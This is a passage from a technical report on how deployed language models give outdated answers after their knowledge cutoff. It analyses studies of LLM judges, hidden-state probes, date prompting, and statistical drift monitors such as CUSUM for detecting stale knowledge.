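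Other informal tests gave mixed results. Marcus found that ChatGPT had apparently stopped making the error within a couple of hours. But in an article updated on 5 January, Republic World (2026) reports that ChatGPT found news of the capture, treated it as speculation and rejected the premise. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the event. The question was worded differently from WIRED's. A few replies from services that change constantly also can't show how common such denials are.

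ChatGPT did not accept the question's assumption that the capture had happened, whereas many models accepted the made-up events in PhantomBench. This is possibly because ChatGPT's training data contained a great deal about Maduro as president, while nothing contradicts a story about a made-up strike. If so, models would tend to invent answers about new names and deny surprising news about well-known people.

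ChatGPT's denial contained none of the phrases that a hedge counter searches for, such as a mention of a knowledge cutoff or a statement that it lacked information. It combined an outdated fact, that Maduro was in power, with an invented explanation for the user's supposed mistake. If the model gave the same denial every time, its semantic entropy would be 0. Perplexity's phrase "as of late 2025" might register as a hedge, but it supported a false claim instead of indicating that the claim could be outdated.

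A judging model could instead classify the denial as appropriate caution if it has no information about the capture and follows the rules of AbstentionBench, which counts correcting a false assumption as abstention. The phrase counter would record the denial as an ordinary answer, so both methods would miss the error.

An operator could count denials as a separate category. Suppose 50 of 10,000 daily replies reject something in the user's question. After a major event, 150 users ask about it in place of other questions, and the model denies it each time. The denial rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, and nearly all the extra denials concern the same name. But a widespread hoax would produce the same pattern, because the model would correctly deny the false story. The operator can use the count to identify which story to check, but would still need other sources to determine whether it is true.

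### Judging models with outdated knowledge

An operator might instead monitor the hallucination rate, the share of answers that contain false claims. Checking answers by hand is slow, so operators may use a model to judge them, but that model has its own knowledge cutoff.

Suppose a service gives 1,000 factual answers a day. The judge correctly flags 100 of them as inventions. Another 50 concern facts that change after the judge's cutoff, and the judge relies only on its own knowledge.

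| Situation | Wrong answers | Answers the judge marks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 50 facts change | 100 | 100 |
| After the change, with the same model | 150 | 100 |
| After the change, with an updated model | 100 | 150 |

The measured rate stays at 10% when the answers become outdated, because the judge accepts the old facts. It rises to 15% when the operator installs a model that gives the new facts. An operator who relied on this rate might undo an update that had removed every outdated answer.

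Without new information, the judge's verdict depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the limit derived earlier applies to it too, and the measured rate can't rise unless the traffic or the model changes. Giving the judge current reference answers or search results removes this limit, but the judge may not follow them.

One possible question in LLMLagBench, for example, is when the boxer George Foreman died, and the correct answer is 21 March 2025. The researchers explain that a model could reply, "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025", and receive a high score because this sounds reasonable. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, would be given the correct date, but its own measured knowledge ends in July 2024, eight months before Foreman died.

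The researchers cite occasional top scores on questions about events after a model's cutoff as evidence that the judge makes errors. One model received full marks on 20 of 252 such questions, or 7.9%. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, so the judge's error rate on these questions may have been lower. The errors were too few to prevent the benchmark from finding the model's cutoff.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured the problem more directly in 13 judging models. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told the judges to grade by the reference, so an answer that matched the false reference should have counted as correct even if it contradicted the judge's own knowledge. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible alternatives. The table gives grading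 accuracy on FreshQA, with the figure for the original reference before the arrow and the figure for the replacement after it.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% → 64.3% | 98.0% → 89.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.5% → 70.3% | 98.8% → 97.4% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 97.7% → 93.9% | 98.8% → 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.1% | 100.0% → 99.7% |

The largest losses came when judges rejected answers that matched the substituted reference. This error would penalise an updated model for naming the new coach. When the researchers instead used the judge's own incorrect answer as the reference, the gap almost disappeared, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied on their own knowledge over the reference.

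The plausible replacements are probably the better guide to superseded facts, since a club's new coach is usually a believable candidate for the job. With these, GPT-4o lost 8.4 percentage points and the other three judges lost hardly any. Judges also lost less on questions whose answers change quickly than on questions with stable answers. But real changes can be as surprising as the random replacements, on which GPT-4o lost 32.8 points, and still lost 21.5 when given a more direct instruction to follow the reference.

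*CLEV* (2025) also found that judging models agreed less with people on FreshQA than on questions about older information. *Task Matters* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the supplied text but contradicted the model's own knowledge. Based on how GPT-5.2 handled such conflicts, the paper suggests that the problem may be greater in newer models. GPT-5's small losses in the experiment by Lee and colleagues are evidence against this, although that experiment did not include GPT-5.2.

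An operator can test a judge with a small set of facts that changed after the judge's cutoff. For each fact, the judge grades both the old and the new answer, once with a current reference and once without. The larger the shares of old answers it accepts and new answers it rejects, the less the operator can trust the hallucination rate it measures on recent subjects.

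## Outdated answers given with confidence

A model that names a club's former coach as the current one is repeating something it learned, so it may show none of the uncertainty that accompanies a gap in its knowledge. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested how well various signals detect such answers, using real positions whose holders had changed. They claim that no method based on uncertainty or correctness can detect these changes, but that a model's hidden states contain a separate signal of them. Their data support only weaker versions of both claims.

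### Posts that changed hands

Elbadry and colleagues took 1,342 facts from Wikidata as it stood on 27 April 2026. Each fact listed everyone who had held a particular role, with exact start and end dates. The roles were head of government, head coach, chair of an organisation and owner. The researchers turned these lists into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year from 2010 to 2026, and put them to six open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

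A question counts as drifted for a model if the person who held the post in that year took over after the model's cutoff. Software compared each answer with the list of holders and sorted the answers into categories. The table shows the five main categories, with examples from Llama 2 7B, whose cutoff was September 2022.

| Category | Drifted? | Whom the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
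| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the time of the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

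The paper's main text describes stale recall as naming someone who was the right answer during training, but the sorting rule in its appendix requires that the person had already left by the cutoff. Thomas Tuchel, for example, left Paris Saint-Germain in December 2020. If a model names the coach who held the job when its training data ended, its answer is obsolete-current. Both are stale answers, but the paper gives entropy figures only for stale recall.

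Most of the wrong answers to drifted questions were confabulations. Across the six models, their share ranged from 52% for Gemma 2 9B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These small models apparently had little information about many of the posts, so the experiment is largely about invented names.

### Why the usual signals scored near chance

The researchers then checked how well each signal separated drifted questions from undrifted ones, using only questions about years after each model's cutoff.

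| Signal | What it uses | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the likeliest tokens | Token probabilities | 0.49 |
| Sequence log-probability | Token probabilities | 0.51 |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained to recognise false statements | Hidden states | 0.53 |
| CCS, which looks for opposite values for a statement and its negation | Hidden states | 0.54 |
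| A classifier trained to predict semantic entropy | Hidden states | 0.57 |
| The researchers' probe, trained to recognise drifted questions | Hidden states | 0.89 |

On average, stale recall was clearly less certain than correct answers, although these scores alone suggest that uncertainty has almost nothing to do with outdated answers. The paper reports an average entropy of 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulations, which puts stale recall almost exactly midway between the other two.

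The contrast probably arises because the test compared drifted questions with all undrifted ones, and the models got most of the undrifted ones wrong too. A signal that rises when a model doesn't know the answer will be high in both groups.

This puts a low ceiling on any measure of correctness. Imagine a perfect detector that gives every wrong answer a score of 1 and every correct answer a score of 0. The drifted answers in the table of categories are all wrong, so they all score 1. Let c be the share of undrifted answers that are correct. A randomly chosen drifted answer then outscores an undrifted one with probability c and ties with it otherwise. Since a tie counts as half,

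AUROC = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

The next table applies this formula to the paper's counts of answers.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Undrifted answers that are correct | AUROC of a perfect correctness detector | AUROC of token entropy | AUROC of the drift probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 16% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
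| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 18% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 24% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Even a detector that never mistook a wrong answer for a right one would average only 0.58 here, about the same as the best existing method. The near-chance results therefore provide little evidence about whether uncertainty can separate outdated answers from correct ones.

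The ceilings are approximate because the counts cover all years, while the test covers only the later ones. The paper lists most of the wrong answers to undrifted questions under categories for "training only", so the test may have left them out. If it did, entropy should have scored much better than 0.53, given how far apart the averages are.

### What an entropy threshold would catch

Comparing stale answers with correct answers alone is more relevant to an operator. Elbadry and colleagues set a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, and 55% of stale answers fell below it. The share ranged from 37% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72% for Qwen 2.5 7B, although Qwen gave only 18 stale answers. They also report that 31% of stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

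The paper does not specify which answers the 80th percentile refers to. If it refers to correct answers, a detector with this threshold catches 45% of stale answers at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to the median entropy of correct answers catches 69% at a false-alarm rate of 50%. Drawing the ROC curve as straight lines through these two points gives an AUROC of about 0.64, which is weak but better than chance. If the percentile refers to all answers, most of which were wrong and had high entropy, fewer than 20% of correct answers would exceed the threshold and the signal would be somewhat better.

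The appendix does not resolve the question. It states that lower percentile thresholds miss more stale answers, but if the detector flags everything above the threshold, lowering the threshold cannot make it miss more.

Because outdated answers are rare, a weak signal is much less useful to an operator. Suppose 500 of 10,000 live answers are outdated and the rest are correct. A detector that catches 45% of the outdated answers and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones produces 225 justified flags and 1,900 false alarms, so only about 11% of its flags are right. The 7,875 unflagged answers still include 275 outdated ones, so the share of outdated answers among them falls only from 5% to 3.5%.

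The result hardly changes if the percentile refers to all answers. The detector would then flag 2,000 of the 10,000 answers, and 225 of those flags, again about 11%, would be correct. In either case, checking a flagged answer would be about twice as productive as checking a random one.

These numbers may be too optimistic for a fact like the club's coach. When a model names a coach who left before its cutoff, its training data often includes the successor's name too, and competition between the two names could raise entropy. When it names the most recent coach in its training data, there may be no competing name. Obsolete-current answers could therefore have lower entropy than stale recall, but the paper doesn't report whether they do.

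Its explanation for the poor result of semantic entropy also needs support. According to the appendix, stale answers are perfectly self-consistent because the model retrieves the same outdated name in every sample, but the paper gives no figures for this. An average entropy of 1.99 corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens if the researchers used natural logarithms, or four if they used base 2. Some of that spread may come from different ways to begin the same answer, but it would be surprising if sampling never produced another name.

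### A probe for drifted questions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. Elbadry and colleagues took the hidden state h at the first meaningful token of each answer and calculated

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here p is the estimated probability that the question has drifted. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit known examples, and a penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero. The researchers trained a separate probe on each layer and reported the best layer for each model. They set aside a fifth of the facts, along with all the questions about them, to test the probes on facts not used in training.

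A post can drift only after the cutoff, so a probe could score well just by recognising late years in the questions. AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 with all years included, and between 0.83 and 0.95 when the researchers restricted both training and testing to years after the cutoff. The best layer also changed in five of the six models under this restriction.

Probes could also separate stale recall from confabulation, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Their average entropies were 1.99 and 2.93, which suggests that the two can also be distinguished in the output, although the paper describes them as indistinguishable there.

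Its evidence for this description comes from tracing how much each layer contributed to the score of the answer token. The contributions followed similar paths for stale and confabulated answers, with correlations between 0.82 and 1.00. But a correlation compares only the shapes of two paths. If every layer contributed half as much to a confabulated answer as to a stale one, the correlation would still be 1, even though the model could be much less confident in the confabulated answer.

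### Tests of independence

The stronger claim, that existing methods are blind by construction, depends on a comparison of directions. A probe's weights point in a particular direction in the space of hidden states. The researchers trained two further probes, one for correctness and one for uncertainty, and measured the cosine between each pair of directions:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|).

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosines involving the drift probe had absolute values between 0.01 and 0.14, and the median for drift and uncertainty was 0.019.

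Small cosines are normal in such large spaces. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The result shows that the probes differ, as almost any two unrelated probes would.

Elbadry and colleagues also note that probes at right angles can still give correlated scores, so they ran further tests:

- The scores of the drift and uncertainty probes had correlations of at most 0.20 in size, and those of the drift and correctness probes at most 0.12.
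- They removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and trained a new drift probe on what was left. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.001.
- They repeated the removal ten times for each property, retraining the classifier each time to find what remained. The drift probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.012 for correctness and 0.007 for uncertainty.

Together, these tests are good evidence that the probe is not just measuring correctness or uncertainty. They don't rule out that uncertainty contains some information about outdated answers. Most of the questions had wrong answers whether or not they had drifted, so a weak relationship between drift and correctness is expected in this dataset.

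A comparison of averages even suggests the opposite. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for undrifted questions from the average for drifted ones, and did the same for uncertainty and correctness. In all six models, the drift direction had a positive cosine with the uncertainty direction (0.09 to 0.60) and a negative cosine with the correctness direction. They attribute the overlap to other features, such as unfamiliar names, that a trained probe learns to ignore. That may be right, but a monitor could still use a feature that tends to accompany drift.

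### What the probe may be responding to

The probe's score for a given question, like any signal from a fixed model, stays the same when the world changes. The information about what had changed came from the training labels, which were based on Wikidata in 2026. The probe could learn from these labels which kinds of question tend to have answers that change.

A classifier could reach the AUROC range reported for the probes without any information about an individual club or company. Suppose a test has 100 questions about football coaches, 80 of which have drifted, and 100 about company owners, 10 of which have drifted. The classifier gives every coach question the same high score and every owner question the same low score. Of all pairs of a drifted and an undrifted question, it ranks 73% correctly and ties on 25%, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

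Other clues could also help predict drift. A question about 2026 is more likely to have drifted than one about 2024, so limiting the test to later years weakens the year shortcut but doesn't eliminate it. A coach already in a fourth season in the training data is more likely to have left than one who has just arrived.

*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that models represent changeable facts differently. It compared facts that can change, such as who is president, with facts that can't, and consistently found differences in confidence and internal representations across six language models. However, *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues) reports that linear probes can pick up surface word patterns instead of the property researchers want to measure.

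A classifier trained on the same labels but shown only the text of each question would be a useful control, but Elbadry and colleagues don't report one. Instead, they compared models with different cutoffs. For posts that changed hands between the two cutoffs, they gave both models the same questions and scored each model with its own probe. The model with the earlier cutoff scored higher in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons, across 12 pairs of models. They argue that this rules out every explanation based on the input, because the input was identical.

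But although the comparison uses the same questions for each model, the probes also had different training labels. Pennsylvania's governor changed in January 2023, so a question about the governor in 2024 counts as drifted for Llama 2 and as undrifted for Qwen 2.5. Even two classifiers that saw only the text would score this question differently if one were trained on Llama 2's labels and the other on Qwen 2.5's.

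The test also seems to have reused questions from training. The held-out fifth of the 3,511 questions is about 700, but the comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen 2.5 used 985, so at least 280 or so must have come from outside it. The number is probably much larger, because 985 is close to the total number of questions that had drifted for only one of the two models. On the reused questions, the probes may partly have reproduced labels they had learned in training.

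The researchers' attempt to steer the models is more informative. They calculated the average difference between hidden states for stale recall and for correct answers, using only questions about heads of government. Removing the direction of this difference while the models answered changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and between 4% and 9% of answers from three other models, so the models apparently made little use of it.

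Strengthening the direction had a clearer effect. In all five models tested, it lowered the outdated name's score and raised the current holder's, though the rise in Llama 2 was close to zero. Similar shifts between names occurred when the original answer was correct or invented. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects "holder competition", meaning how strongly alternative names were active during retrieval, rather than staleness itself.

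This fits the idea that the probe responds to volatility. A club that had five coaches in the years before the cutoff has many competing names in the training data and is also more likely than most to have changed coach since. But the experiment steered the model along a different direction from the probe's, so it is only indirect evidence about the probe.

An operator could still use an estimate of volatility to decide which questions to send to a search engine. But public records of how often such posts change hands might provide a similar estimate without access to hidden states. Training the probe also requires a large set of facts that changed after the cutoff, and an operator who has those can check the model's answers about them directly.

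### Changes that a model has learned but doesn't apply

Llama 2's answer that Toshiba owned Dynabook in 2020 is outdated too, but the drift probe is not supposed to flag it. Sharp took over the company in 2018, well before the model's cutoff, so the question counts as undrifted. The probe's average score for such anachronisms was negative in all six models. Gemma 2 9B produced 545 of them, compared with 127 stale-recall and obsolete-current answers combined. Many of the 545 were about years long past, so the ratio would be different for users asking about the present.

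Phan and Nguyen found the same problem when they asked recent flagship models about Vietnam's provinces. Their design separates what a model has learned from how it answers by default. They counted a model as having learned about the 2025 reform if it placed at least half of 80 old addresses in the right new province when the question mentioned the reform. They then asked the same questions without mentioning it.

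Most of the 20 models that passed this test reverted to the old provinces in their answers, and GPT-5.5 gave only the old province every time. Six did somewhat better, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which gave the new province alone in just over half of cases, and Grok-4.7, which did so in 41%.

Naming the reform brought eight models to 100%, but it also revealed that a merger had taken place, which made guessing easier. Three models that had failed the test rose from 0% to between 19% and 43%, probably by guessing a neighbouring province. When the question gave only a recent month and year, these three stayed at 8% or below.

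A date is a weaker hint than the name of the reform, but six of the 20 models still reached 100% with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the new province alone 20% of the time with a date and 78% of the time with the reform named, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 14% to 60%.

The models may have read the question as being about the old map because the addresses contained the old province. To test this, Phan and Nguyen removed the province, leaving the ward and its abolished district. Even then, 19 of the 20 models gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. When Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names, with no district, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first 85% to 93% of the time, which suggests that an old-style address does influence these two models' answers. But for ward names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old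 province 82% of the time.

### Where the date goes

In a follow-up experiment, Phan and Nguyen found that models often give outdated answers even when the system prompt states the date. They asked about the 80 addresses without naming a province and put "today is [date]" in the system prompt. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases.

Starting the question with "as of" and the month worked better than putting the date in the system prompt. For GPT-6 without reasoning, it reduced the share of answers with only the old province by a further 74 percentage points. With reasoning turned on, it eliminated such answers in seven of eight models. When the date was in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province in 70% to 78% of cases, even with reasoning.

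The researchers also offered six models a tool for looking up the date, without telling them to use it. Five never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions but gave the old province every time. A model with access to a clock or a search engine can therefore still give an outdated answer if nothing in the question prompts it to check.

These follow-up tests cover one reform in one language, mostly with one run per question. Phan and Nguyen designed them after seeing their first results, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

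### Signs of doubt in outdated answers

Phan and Nguyen did not measure entropy or stated confidence, but the models' answers give some indication of what an operator would see. Their prompts asked for only the name, which discourages hedging. When they removed this instruction for three models, the typical answer grew from 8 or 9 characters to between 50 and 61, but 95% to 100% of the answers still named only the old province.

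Some Claude models gave more warning. In 70% of its answers to the original questions, Fable 5.1 gave the old province and added that it had changed. Opus 5.5 named the old province and then the new one in 30% of its answers. A person would probably understand these answers, but software that extracts the first province named would record only the old one.

Repeated sampling would also reveal the conflict in some models. When the researchers ran the same 80 questions three times without a date, Sonnet 5.5's answers fell into the same category all three times on only 56% of the questions. On the rest, its answers varied between categories such as old province, new province and both, so semantic entropy should be high on many of them. Semantic entropy would be close to zero for a model like GPT-5.5 that always gives the old province, even though it has learned about the reform.

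An operator could catch more of these cases by asking each question again with "as of" and the current month added, then comparing the two answers. When the question included a recent date, the share of answers giving only the old province fell to 19% or less in 18 of the 20 models, so the two answers would often differ. The check would work less well for Haiku 5.5, which still gave only the old province in 62% of cases.

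Adding the date can also make correct answers wrong. On wards in unchanged provinces, the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 fell by 18 to 21 percentage points, as they placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province. Accuracy changed by no more than 3 points for GPT-6 and the Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable models with knowledge of the reform, so a disagreement between their answers with and without the date would be much better evidence of an outdated fact.

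Asking a model again with a newer date and comparing its answers can't help if the new fact is missing from its weights. Phan and Nguyen also tested seven small models that did not know about the reform, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Where both the province and the ward had changed, 88% to 95% of their answers matched the old map and at most 1% were correct.

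## Raising an alarm from a stream of answers

A signal too weak to identify a single outdated answer may still reveal a change when averaged over thousands of answers. A monitor compares recent answers with earlier ones and raises an alarm when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *LLMLagBench* used the PELT algorithm to find changes in a complete series, but a monitor must detect them while answers are still arriving.

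### Reference window, signal and test

The operator first chooses a reference window, a set of answers from a period that counts as normal. For outdated knowledge, there may be no such period. GPT-6 Astra came out about four months after its stated cutoff, so its answers from the first week would already include some about facts that had changed since the cutoff. A monitor that uses that week as its reference can detect only problems that arise later.

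*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in long conversations, where a decline began at the first turn, so the data used to define normal behaviour included it. One monitor was still collecting reference values when the first planned change occurred at turn 34, and could not raise an alarm before turn 40. In a replay where each item was a whole session, the best detector raised an alarm after the change in only 6.7% of cases, at thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5%.

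The operator computes a signal for each answer, such as its token entropy or a score of 1 if it hedges and 0 if it doesn't. A statistical test compares the recent signals with those in the reference window.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores in two windows. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference answers that score at most x, and F_new(x) the same share of recent answers. The test uses the largest gap between the two,

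D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|.

For a 5% chance of a false alarm with n answers in each window, the threshold for D is about 1.36 · √(2/n), or 0.136 when n is 200. The test can detect changes that leave the average the same, such as when users ask more very easy questions and more very difficult ones. But the 5% applies to each comparison, so an operator who runs the test every day will get about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

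The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up evidence as answers arrive, so the operator doesn't have to choose a length for the recent window. It goes back to the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the same framework for monitoring language models. Let f₀(s) be the probability of a signal s in normal traffic, and f₁(s) its probability after the change that the operator wants to detect. Starting from C₀ = 0, the monitor calculates

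C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + ln[f₁(s_t) / f₀(s_t)])

after each answer, and raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose 5% of answers about football normally contain a hedge, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 32.5%. Each hedged answer adds ln(0.325/0.05) = 1.87 to the sum, and each answer without a hedge subtracts 0.34. In normal traffic the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change it grows by an average of about 0.38 per answer.

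For a signal such as entropy, whose exact distribution the operator may not know, a common version is

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k),

where z_t is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's score exceeds the reference average, and k is about half the rise that the operator wants to detect.

The threshold h depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. With the first version of the formula, the average number of answers before a false alarm is at least eʰ. Setting h to 9.2 therefore gives an average of at least about 10,000 football answers between false alarms, and a real change to 32.5% would take roughly 24 answers (9.2/0.38) to detect.

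This guarantee assumes that the operator knows the normal rate and that the answers are independent. But one user may ask five related questions, or thousands of users may send the same question after a news story. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* therefore suggests modelling each signal conditional on earlier ones. A simpler option is to replay many stretches of past traffic, record the highest value of C_t in each, and set h so that only 5% of these maxima exceed it.

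### How a new subject disappears in the average

Suppose a model hedges in 5% of its answers normally and in 60% of those about new concepts. If new concepts make up 2% of traffic, the overall rate rises only to

0.98 · 5% + 0.02 · 60% = 6.1%.

For two windows of equal size, the number of answers needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the hedging rates before and after the change. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. With rates of 5% and 6.1%, n is about 6,800.

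If the operator sorts questions by topic, all the new concepts might fall into one group and make up half of its questions. That group's hedging rate would then rise to 32.5%, and about 28 answers per window would be enough.

| What the monitor watches | Share of new concepts | Hedging rate after the change | Answers needed per window | Total traffic needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
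| All answers | 2% | 6.1% | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| One topic group, 4% of traffic | 50% | 32.5% | 28 | 700 |

A service with 500 answers a day would need about two weeks to fill the larger window and a day and a half to fill the smaller one. The difference grows quickly for rarer subjects. If new concepts made up 1% of traffic instead of 2%, monitoring all answers would require about 26,000 answers per window.

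A more sensitive signal than the hedging rate wouldn't solve the problem, because by the limit derived earlier, a 2% change in traffic can shift the distribution of any signal by at most 0.02. Even if every question about a new concept received a score never seen before, a gap of that size would reach the threshold of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test only with windows of about 9,200 answers.

Watching many groups also means running many tests. With 25 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. Dividing the 5% equally among the groups keeps the overall chance at 5% or less, but raises the number of answers needed in the affected group from 28 to 55. Collecting those 55 would take about 1,400 answers in total, which is still five times faster than watching the overall rate.

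Grouping can make detection slower if the groups don't match the change. If the new concepts are spread evenly over 25 groups, they still make up only 2% of each group, and each group needs 6,800 answers of its own. Grouping by topic, such as football or one programming library, is therefore likely to work better than grouping by type of prompt, such as questions and requests. Very narrow topics can lack reference answers, however. A group for the club's new coach has none from before her appointment, so the operator would have to compare its answers with earlier ones about football in general.

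No grouping helps with "Who coaches the club?", because the model hedges equally often on this question before and after the coach leaves.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a local change that overall measures missed. It reports one of the few tests on data from a later period, although the model was a small classifier for toxic comments, not a chat model. The researchers trained it on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017.

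| Measure | Change on the later comments | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall distance between the texts | 0.0775 | 0.30 | No |
| Average entropy of the classifier's predictions | +0.0065 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments attacking people's identity | +0.0325 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +0.0123 | 0.005 | Yes |

Entropy hardly changed while the share of missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points. Both successful monitors used human labels, which the operator of a live service would get late or never. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the researchers chose the thresholds as operating points instead of deriving them from a false-alarm rate. The threshold for text distance was so high that DynaHate, a separate dataset of deliberately difficult hate speech, didn't reach it either. But entropy rose by 0.2188 on DynaHate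 and raised an alarm, so it can detect a large change in the kind of text.

### Detectors on simulated streams

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on models that choose from a fixed list of options. The normal tasks were classifying news articles and film reviews and answering two sets of general questions. Each test stream contained 200 normal items, followed by 200 of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a changed task. There were 50 streams for each task and level of change. The researchers set every threshold so that at most 5% of 200 simulated streams without a change raised an alarm.

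In one changed task, the model had to sort user requests into 15 intents or "none of the above", and half of the requests matched none of the intents. This is a rough counterpart to new concepts. In another task, the mix of correct labels changed, for example when most news articles came from a few categories. The table gives the percentage of fully changed streams that each detector caught, first for Qwen3-0.6B and then for Qwen3-4B.

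| Detector | Different subject area | Requests with no matching intent | Different mix of correct labels | False alarms on new unchanged streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the highest option probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 5 |
| CUSUM on entropy | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| CUSUM on distance from earlier inputs | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Test on the frequency of predicted labels | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 6 / 10 |

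The poor result for entropy is surprising because the highest probability, a closely related measure, did well. The number of options may explain the difference. Three of the four unfamiliar tasks offered between 16 and 77 options, while the normal tasks had at most about four. More options tend to lower the highest probability even if the subject is familiar. The researchers normalised entropy, which probably removed much of this effect. If so, part of the highest-probability detector's success came from the longer lists of options and would not carry over to open-ended chat.

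The intent requests also came from a different dataset than the normal tasks, so detectors may have responded to the new style of text rather than to the requests that matched no intent.

Dilution also lowered the detection rate. With Qwen3-4B, the highest-probability detector caught 94% of the streams when all the later items came from the intent task, but only 34% when half of them did.

None of the confidence or distance measures detected a change in the mix of labels, because each item still looked normal and the model remained equally confident. The label test detected it by comparing how often the model predicted each label in the last 50 items with the reference frequencies. Detection took about 36 items on average, but the test's false-alarm rate was 10% with Qwen3-4B, twice the target.

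The label test worked because the articles had changed, which changed the model's predictions. That doesn't happen when users keep asking the same questions, so this result doesn't mean the test can detect superseded facts. The alarm also doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, since the changed mix did not reduce accuracy in general.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Another approach is to convert confidence scores into an estimate of accuracy, which is easier to interpret than an alarm. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), is a simple method for this. It uses a labelled set once to choose a confidence threshold t for which

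share of labelled answers with confidence of at least t = accuracy on the labelled set.

The estimated accuracy on new traffic is then the share of new answers with confidence of at least t.

For example, if 800 of 1,000 labelled answers are correct, the threshold is the score that exactly 800 answers reach. Some answers that reach it will be wrong, but an equal number of correct answers will score below it, so the two errors cancel. If only 700 of the next 1,000 live answers reach the threshold, the estimated accuracy falls to 70%.

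The method works only if the two errors still cancel when the threshold is applied to the new traffic. They no longer cancel when the correct answers change. Suppose 100 of the 800 correct answers become outdated while users ask the same questions. The model gives the same answers with the same confidence, so the estimate remains 80% although accuracy has fallen to 70%.

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) extends the idea to long answers. Its method calculates entropy at each token from the 20 most likely tokens, then summarises these entropies with up to 17 statistics, including their average, maximum and sum. A small classifier trained on labelled examples uses these statistics to predict whether an answer is correct. The average of these predictions over a group of answers is the group's estimated accuracy.

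They tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of science and mathematics questions. In one setup, they trained the classifier on an easy set and a very difficult one, then used it to estimate accuracy on the other eight. They also tried to reproduce the scores that a judging model gave to answers in 11 categories of real user requests. For each category, they trained on the other ten. The table gives results for six of the models.

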